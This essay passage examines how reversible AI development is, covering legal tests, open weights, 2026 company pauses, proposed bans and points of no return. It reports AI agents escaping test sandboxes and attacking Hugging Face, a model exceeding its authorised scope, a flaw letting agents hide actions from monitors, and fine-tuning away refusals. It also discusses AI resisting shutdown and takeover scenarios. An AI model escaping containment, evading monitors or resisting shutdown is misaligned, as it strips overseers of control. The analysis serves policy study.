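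Guillouet and Martimort present the cap as a second-best form of the precautionary principle. It is cruder than good judgment, but useful because officials can't be relied on to exercise good judgment. They suggest that independent agencies with long horizons would need such rules less if they retained what earlier officials learned. The model is about environmental stocks and makes strong simplifications, but its account of pessimism applies to any claim that a point of no return has passed. People usually make that claim as a warning, but someone who believes it, and also believes that nothing can now affect the outcome, has lost a reason for restraint. A false claim can therefore do serious damage.

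### Irreversibility as a test in law and company policy

The best-known legal rule on irreversibility is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but the United Nations climate convention of the same year contains very similar wording.

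Principle 15 is milder than its admirers and critics often suggest. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not tell governments to ban whatever might be harmful. Because it calls for cost-effective measures, governments can still take the losses from delay into account. In the earlier example, a government could not ignore the 30 percent chance of harm merely because the harm is uncertain, but it could still choose between 14 and 28. The phrase "serious or irreversible" is loose, since read literally it covers trivial losses that are irreversible. The declaration also never defines "irreversible", so the term is open to all the ambiguities that Buhr and colleagues found in the scientific literature.

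The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider several factors before it adds a new use of AI to the high-risk category, which carries stricter duties. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcomes with the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, so a company cannot argue, for example, that an unjust refusal of benefits did no lasting harm because the claimant won an appeal two years later. The Commission must also consider the system's likely benefits.

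In July 2025 the Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify other systemic risks, signatories consider three essential features, including a significant impact on the Union's market, and six contributing ones, including harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. This last feature covers both permanent changes and lasting ones that take extraordinary effort or resources to repair. Grouping the two is sensible for a screening test, but the code does not specify whose effort or resources count.

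OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to measure and guard against. The second version, from April 2025, set five criteria for the categories of risk that OpenAI would track most closely. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" meant that AI adds something to the dangers that already existed, and "instantaneous or irremediable" meant that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

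Irreversibility counts for more here than in the European code, because a slow harm that people could repair falls outside the closest tracking however large it is. This is reasonable, because a company can respond to such a harm after release, as Gans recommends. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a harm is repairable. Doctors, pilots and pupils who rely on software may gradually lose skills, and nobody has yet measured how well those skills come back. Whether a company tracks this risk closely could therefore depend on whether it assumes the skills will recover. Whether repair is "feasible" also depends on who has to act and what they can spend, so a government could take a slow harm out of the closest tracking by paying for the means to repair it.

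All of these tests concern whether the harm can be reversed. Bergen's first condition is whether anyone can stop the technology itself, which is often easier to check before release. A harm that would take years to build up is much less dangerous if the developer can withdraw the model in an afternoon than if thousands of strangers hold copies.

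## Which steps in AI development can be taken back today?

Some steps in AI development are much easier to take back than others. Researchers publish methods. Companies build data centres, train models in them, and then sell access to a model or give away copies. Companies and governments also make commitments about how they will carry out these steps. The table covers the party best placed to reverse each step.

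| Step | Can that party stop it? | Can it undo the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Only before publication | No, because readers keep what they learned |
| Releasing open weights | Only before the first download | Hardly, because strangers keep working copies |
| Serving a model from the company's own machines | Yes, within hours | In part, though customers keep what the model produced |
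| Training a model | Yes, at almost any moment | Mostly, by deleting the result, though the money is gone |
| Running a data centre | Yes, by switching it off | In part, by selling or reusing the chips and the site |
| Making a commitment | Yes, unless a law or contract prevents it | It depends on what others did because they trusted it |

### Published methods and open weights

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Google could not have taken it back a year later, because thousands of people had read the paper and many had built on it. AI companies now keep more of their methods secret, but this protects only unpublished methods. Knowing a method is not enough to build one of the most capable models, which also takes a great many specialised chips and engineers who have trained large models before.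 The ability to build these models therefore spreads more slowly than knowledge of the methods, as happened with the atomic bomb.

Open weights remove most of that delay. Weights are the billions of numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it again. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's planned open model for more safety tests. He said nobody can recall weights once they are out, the Greek news site Liberal.gr (2025) reported. OpenAI released the model the following month. The larger of its two versions is about 60 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

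A company can delete its own copy of a model's weights and ask websites to delete theirs, but private copies work without any connection to the company. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. Licence terms don't help much, because a company can't enforce them against users it can't identify. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

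Hardware still limits who can run a large open model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte of memory, which takes 13 chips of 80 gigabytes. Few people own that many, so most users rent them or pay someone else to run the model. A government could require cloud companies to refuse to run it, if the companies could tell which model a customer was using. The hardware limit weakens over time, since chips improve and users can compress the weights with some loss of quality.

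Open models also lose users as they age, because their developers stop correcting faults and better models appear. But a file doesn't decay as the tritium in a warhead does, so an old model becomes obsolete only as other technology improves. This reduces some dangers much more than others. An old model that can find flaws in software becomes less dangerous as programmers fix those flaws, but one that can explain how to make a pathogen will explain it just as well in ten years.

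Keeping a company's best model closed delays the spread of its capabilities only until an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. Its November 2024 report, which used different methods, had put the gap at about a year. If the later estimate is right, a company that withholds its weights delays the spread of that level of capability by about three months, unless the developers of open models hold back too. The gap in particular skills can be much larger than the average.

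### What a company can switch off

When a model runs only on its developer's machines, users access it over the internet and never receive the weights. The developer can end access for everyone at once, and a government can force it to do so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with American export controls. Fable 5 later became available again. The suspension resulted from rules about who may receive a technology, and Anthropic did not need to discover anything new about the models to lift it.

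Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the code it has written from customers' products. Rivals may also have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Customers may object too. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Both removals were technically possible, but the number of people who had grown attached to the model made the first one harder to sustain.

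A company can also fail to notice that it needs to stop something. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that let a model act on a computer by itself, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still able to shut them down, as the research director Brian Jackson pointed out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

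Training is easier to interrupt because companies regularly save the model's state and can resume a stopped run later with little lost work. Most large models are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns general abilities from an enormous collection of text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then turn the base model into a product using methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

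In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for that October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept the base model, so it could train a different final version without repeating pre-training. It therefore gave up very little of the underlying capability.

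Data centres are the most visible part of AI development and the most expensive to leave idle. Suppose a company owns $10 billion worth of chips that it expects to use for five years. Leaving them completely idle for six weeks would waste about $230 million of that value. Few pauses cost that much, because the company can use the chips to serve customers during the pause. That flexibility makes a pause cheaper both to begin and to end. A ban on new data centres would leave the existing ones running, and their owners could keep replacing old chips with better ones.

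### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack and allowed the company to strengthen its controls. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*. During those weeks, the journalist M. G. Siegler compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), but called the comparison imperfect because no formal agreement obliged anyone to slow down.

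The second pause began about three weeks after that run restarted. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports.

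The September pause is over, but outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs OpenAI says it has made. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

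No incident prompted Anthropic's pause, by contrast. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026) reports. Smaller research projects continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

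Earlier that year, Anthropic had weakened its promises about pausing. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. As Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Although people usually want a technology to be easy to reverse, a promise of restraint is useful only if it is hard to reverse, and a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's delay in November was still real, but no pledge required it, and it depended on the judgment of the company's leaders, who could later change their minds.

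These episodes show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. OpenAI paused twice in two months, and Anthropic paused in the month it went public. But every completed pause lasted only days or weeks, and the companies kept their staff, chips and model weights. The pauses are therefore better evidence that a company can restart than that it could give up the technology.

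They are even weaker evidence about stopping a whole field. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for good. If the rival continues at the same speed, it catches up in three months and moves on from there, so the frontier is delayed by three months. The delay could be longer if the rival had been copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's engineers go to work for the rival. Anthropic's condition about having a significant lead therefore makes sense, but it also makes the company least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when everyone else is under the most pressure too.

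### Making a pause a shared decision

OpenAI similarly wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that its own September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had stopped without knowing what standards its rivals were following. Proposals for pausing together try to solve both problems. Alaga and Schuett gave an early design in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work too. They would all resume only once they had studied the danger and added adequate safeguards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law.

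In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted governments and companies to develop the means to slow down AI development, including ways to verify a slowdown and to apply the same rules to every company at the same time, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) supports the letter and argues that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, coordination may be impossible when people need it, or may require much cruder methods.

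Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, so he now expects an extra year or two to be very valuable, which makes his case for delay an argument from quasi-option value.

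Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, 2026).

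Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, which protects customers by forbidding rivals from restricting supply by agreement. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News (2026). This legal risk makes a voluntary pause harder to organise, and only a government can remove it.

Governments have moved less far than the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements,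 in which the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his warning against illusions about their differences.

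Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What they must do | Consequence of breaking it |
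|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Give evaluators access like that of employees | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| US–China agreement | The two governments | Talk, and report incidents | Diplomatic damage |
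| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Stop the work it prohibits | Whatever penalties the final law contains |

No arrangement now in force limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. Amodei and OpenAI both proposed such limits on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most capable models. He also recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

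A waiting period slows progress more when each generation of models takes less time to develop. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop a model, and each model has to be ready to help before work on the next begins. A 14-day wait cuts the pace by about a tenth, and a 60-day wait cuts it by a third. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, even the 14-day wait would cut the pace by more than half. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have a large one if AI greatly sped up its own development, which is what Amodei wants. In practice the effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

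OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. One measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies can't easily compare their figures, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those answers, a company that respected the limit would know no more about its rivals than OpenAI did in September.

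### The case against slowing down

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He thinks a halt is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build the most powerful systems first, and he believes that careful developers can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Trump rejects even a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. This suspicion is understandable, because the plan combines cooperation with continued controls on chip exports to China.

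The size of the American lead matters more to this argument than either side usually admits. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten that lead. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a one-year lead, but nearly half of a three-month lead. In either case, the argument about rivals implies that the United States would need a way to verify an agreement with China, not that the agreement would fail.

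Others object to losing the benefits. Amodei's own essay describes how his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, every year of delay will cause deaths that nobody can reverse, as the delay in replacing the rotavirus vaccine did. This objection is strongest against a long halt to everything and weaker against a wait that applies only to using new models to build still newer ones, because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models.

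Critics also distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument about AI is taking place in the open. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but a slowdown would hurt his company's chip sales. Nearly everyone in the dispute has a financial interest, so having one is a poor guide to who is right. But financial interest does affect how long a voluntary pause will last, since a company that pauses partly because it suits its investors may resume development when the pause no longer suits them.

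The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein is one of a few critics who say there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. She says the danger lies in the people who control the technology. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would prevent nothing, and governments would do better to restrict mass surveillance and automated weapons, which existing systems already make possible.

### Proposals for a lasting ban

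The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI, rather than just a slowdown. They also argue that ordinary safety work could make such a ban less likely, because each small accident that engineers prevent is one fewer warning to the public. They suggest that campaigners might do better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

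In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept the aim but criticise the method. They doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm now to secure a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that accidents would persuade people. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system might give no warning. The attack on Hugging Face fits their worry fairly well. It contributed to two pauses, a series of essays and a bill in Congress, but no government has banned anything, and Amodei says the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

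Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative is to use anger about lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses could demand an international ban, and they would have more members and political influence than AI safety groups. Gradual change would not work as well, because governments could calm people with small concessions and workers might blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing measures that would soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements, and that the plan might backfire if the public found out.

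The plan also runs into the Collingridge dilemma, because by the time enough people had lost their jobs to demand a ban, businesses would depend on AI and a ban would be very expensive. Sterri and Skjelbred propose only to freeze AI at the level it has reached, leaving the systems already in use in place, which would avoid part of this cost. But a freeze would not give the displaced workers their jobs back, so it is not obvious that they would campaign for it.

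Sterri and Skjelbred are more convincing about what a ban should cover. If governments banned only the deployment of advanced AI, they argue, investors could keep funding research while waiting for the ban to end. The models would improve, the temptation to use them would grow, and their eventual release would be more sudden than if people had adopted them gradually. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale when a company stops releasing models but keeps developing them.

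A lasting ban would also have to become stricter over time, because one that covered only large training runs would gradually stop working as methods improved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, training that needs 30,000 chips today would need about one chip ten years from now. The trend may not last that long, and a ban on research would slow it. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but research into better methods would be much harder to detect because it needs far fewer people and chips.

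## Could advanced AI end people's ability to change course?

If a ban on AI research gradually stops working, governments can still replace it with a better one. Some writers fear that AI systems, or the few people who command them, will one day block any attempt to correct such a failure. Others expect people to keep control of AI much as they have with earlier technologies.

### The last day to act

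The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people who want to reduce the risk of AI taking over the world should plan around the day they lose most of their ability to do so, rather than the day of the takeover, which could come years later. Someone who expects a takeover in ten years and spends six of them earning credentials may start work too late to help.

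Kokotajlo gives three examples of how AI could end people's ability to change course. In the first, a company has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. It runs only on the company's own machines, but nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and rivals are about to release their own. There is no time to persuade the rivals to stop, so it is already too late, even if their systems need years to take over. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that opponents can't win political support for slowing them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that no government will listen to warnings about AI.

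He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change. Its worst effects arrive long after the emissions that cause them, so people should focus on the period when they can still act.

Reviewers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that influence usually fades rather than ending on a particular day, and that a point of no return depends on the means available. Suppose someone drops a ball from a tall tower, and a net can catch it only while it is falling at less than 20 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, the point of no return comes about two seconds after the drop. With a net that can catch a ball moving twice as fast, it comes after about four seconds, so the time can't be worked out from the ball alone. Taken far enough, this reasoning could put the point of no return for AI in 1837, when Charles Babbage described a programmable computer, because he could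 have kept the idea to himself.

Kokotajlo wrote in the essay that people might lose control gradually over several years, or might already be losing it. He has since explained that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, which rules out dates in the past. But someone still has to decide how much loss counts. For example, a government's chance of forcing companies to withdraw a dangerous class of AI systems might depend on when it starts.

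| Year the government starts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 55% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

The date of the point of no return depends on the cut-off used to define it, even though the government faces the same facts in every case. If the cut-off is half the chance's original value, the point comes in year 3. If it is 10 percent, the point comes in year 6, and if it is 5 percent, in year 7. With a cut-off of 1 percent, it has not come by year 8.

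A single date can also mislead people. A government that chose the 10 percent cut-off and waited until year 5, the last year before its deadline, would have let its chance fall from 60 to 12 percent. Waiting from year 2 to year 3 lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, the largest drop in any year, while waiting from year 7 to year 8 lowers it by only 2. Even a 2 percent chance may be worth a great effort if the alternative is extinction.

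Preparation can give officials more time to withdraw. If they rehearsed the withdrawal, and this delayed the decline in its chance of success by two years, the chance would not fall below 10 percent until year 8.

### When the switch works but nobody will use it

Some writers distinguish a hard point of no return, after which nobody can switch AI systems off, from a soft one, after which people could switch them off but no longer have the political will. For example, a government might depend on AI for its army, tax revenue and hospitals, and fear that a rival would keep its own systems running. Those who stress the soft version expect it to come first and think it could be nearly as final. OpenAI faced a very small version of this problem in 2025, when users' complaints led it to restore a model it had just removed.

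One reply is that political will can return. In the autumn of 2010, the German parliament voted to extend the lives of the country's nuclear reactors by an average of about twelve years. Within days of the Fukushima accident the following March, the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022. AI policy could reverse in a similar way if mass unemployment brought opponents of AI to power, or if the leader of a large authoritarian state decided that the technology was too dangerous.

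Defenders of the soft version answer that people could lose the ability to form the will to govern AI, which is worse than lacking interest. AI companies and their systems might supply so much of a government's money, information and advice that no independent will to govern them remains. This is a much stronger claim and would need its own evidence.

People's beliefs about political will can also weaken or strengthen it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if voters and ministers become convinced that nobody will ever restrain AI, few will bother to organise. But Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, so a warning about a point of no return could instead produce the opposition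 that keeps society from reaching it.

A country that has lost the will to switch off its AI systems can still change course if it regains that will while people can still switch them off. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of regaining the will each year. If people can still switch the systems off for another ten years, the chance that the country will regain the will in time is 89 percent. With five years it is 67 percent, and with two years it is 36 percent. A soft point of no return is therefore final only if something keeps the will from returning, or if a hard one follows too soon.

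### Losing control to AI systems

The hard version is easiest to imagine as a conflict between people and AI systems. Even without hating anyone, a system with a goal its developers did not intend may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept this argument but say it doesn't imply that every capable system must seek power or resist its operators.

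They also distinguish three permanent outcomes that people often confuse: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no real influence over civilisation's long-term direction and no realistic way to regain it. Evidence for a lesser disaster is not evidence for a greater one. For example, an AI system that could wreck the world economy would still need another way to kill everybody, since people live in many places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure.

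Many developments would make AI harder, but not impossible, to switch off. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026), a report on how computing could destabilise societies, warns about software agents that run on blockchains, which are shared databases maintained by many independent computers. No single operator can deactivate such an agent, and the report calls these deployments "effectively irrevocable". That is probably accurate for a single regulator. But the computers still need people to supply electricity, repairs and new chips. A government that knew which data centres held the copies could cut off their power. If it didn't know, several governments together could cut power to all data centres, though this would do terrible harm to everyone who relied on them. The agents would therefore belong near the far end of Verbruggen's scale, but not at it, because a large enough coalition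 could still remove them.

People would no longer be able to change course once AI systems controlled their own supply of power, chips and repairs and could also defeat any attempt to shut them down by force. If the systems lacked either ability, people could still attack them or let them wear out by refusing to work for them. The systems might not need to wait for fully automated factories, because people who had been bribed, deceived or threatened could do the work instead of robots.

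No known AI system is close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew they were its own. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They caution that there is no agreed way to measure either capability or control, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself mean control has become inadequate.

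### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests both because people have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that might face a revolt needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work and the fighting, governments depend less on people and have less reason to serve them, even if the constitution stays the same.

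Each step toward relying on AI might look sensible to the person taking it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a ministry that checks every AI recommendation by hand may be slower than its neighbours. The effects can also spread to politics. Companies that grow rich from AI can fund campaigns, and the politicians they support can write rules that favour more automation.

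A strike shows how replacing workers with AI could make changing course impossible rather than just difficult. Suppose strikers must halt 30 percent of a country's essential work to force the government to negotiate. When people do 90 percent of that work, a third of them have to join. When they do 40 percent, three quarters have to join, which is much harder to organise. Once they do less than 30 percent, a strike will fail even if everyone joins.

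Workers who had lost that power could still vote. A government elected to restrain AI could tax it, restrict it or take it away from its owners, as long as officials, police and soldiers carried out its orders. People would therefore lose the means of reversal once enforcement was handed to systems that no longer need human cooperation and aren't accountable to voters, because whoever controlled those systems could ignore an election. Until then, delegation can make reversal extremely difficult, but a determined majority still has a way to bring it about.

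*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates the timing of this process with a simulation. Governments in the model attend to vivid crises and neglect slow dangers. Experts in prevention move to emergency work or leave, and governments hand more decisions to AI and become even less able to judge those decisions. In the simulation, this ability falls below a critical level within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, together with rules that reserve attention for high-impact issues, delay this point to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

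The result Sahoo calls irreversible is a soft point of no return, because a government below the critical level could in theory rebuild its expertise. Sahoo assumes that a rational government would not, because it would have to spend money for years while crises and AI projects competed for the same funds. Sahoo also proposes remedies, including prevention budgets that only a large majority could change and important decisions that officials must deliberate over without relying on AI. If these would work, the simulated decline depends on institutions that people could choose to change. The simulation's dates can't be based on observations, because no government has yet operated in a world with AGI.

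Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper together with a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic damage build up until society collapses. He argues that in both, harms reinforce one another but nothing counteracts them. Real societies have movements and counter-movements, people resist when they feel pushed, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. He therefore expects the path to branch and sometimes to reverse.

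He is probably right about the early stages, when many people still have jobs to withhold and votes that count. But disempowerment threatens the means a movement would use. If opposition grows only after people's labour has stopped mattering, it may be large and still achieve little. Differences between countries could help if a country that kept people in charge became a model for others, but less so if, as Dafoe's argument suggests, that country fell behind its rivals.

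### Rulers and values that never change

Permanent power could also come from success in controlling AI. If developers learn to make AI systems obey reliably, whoever commands the most powerful ones may never have to give up power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an article from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values or goals and to build institutions that pursued them competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

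Past regimes ended for reasons that AGI might remove. Rulers died, heirs quarrelled, officials stopped believing in the cause, and soldiers changed sides. Digital systems need not age, and their owners can copy them exactly. Suppose each stored copy of a regime's goals has a one-in-a-million chance of being damaged in any year. A single copy would last about a million years on average. If the regime kept three copies in different places, compared them every year and repaired any copy that differed from the other two, it would lose the description only if at least two copies were damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per year. This estimate assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't account for a fault that they all share.

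Storing the goals exactly doesn't settle how to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a regime could decide doubtful cases by restarting stored AI systems, or even detailed digital copies of human minds, that understood the original goals. Rivals are a more serious obstacle, because a regime of this kind could last only if no other power was strong enough to defeat it. The argument therefore applies much more to a dominant state or a worldwide alliance than to one country among many.

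The philosopher William MacAskill worries that values, as well as rulers, could become entrenched. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. In 1700, most powerful societies accepted slavery. If one of them had been able to impose its values on the world permanently, no later movement could have abolished slavery. People today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it, so even a well-meaning group could do lasting harm by locking in its values. MacAskill recommends preserving a variety of moral views and avoiding choices that would close off alternatives.

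Sahoo fears a slower version, in which AI systems still apply 2026 values to people in 2050. Companies now replace their models every few months, so old values would persist only if people stopped revising the systems or lost the ability to. That could happen through neglect, which people can end.

People would lose the means to change course if a regime with no serious rivals had AI enforcers that refused every later instruction to change the regime's goals, even from its own leaders. Germany's constitution forbids amendments to certain principles, including human dignity, but that rule depends on judges, officials and voters to uphold it, and the German people could adopt a new constitution. AI enforcers that always refused to change the regime's goals would leave people no comparable way to reverse them.

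Safety research that makes AI obedient reduces the danger of losing control to AI systems. But the same methods could help a small group hold power forever if there are no limits on who may give the orders and on what the systems may do to people who object.

### The case for a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with much of this view. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future. They expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as past technologies did.

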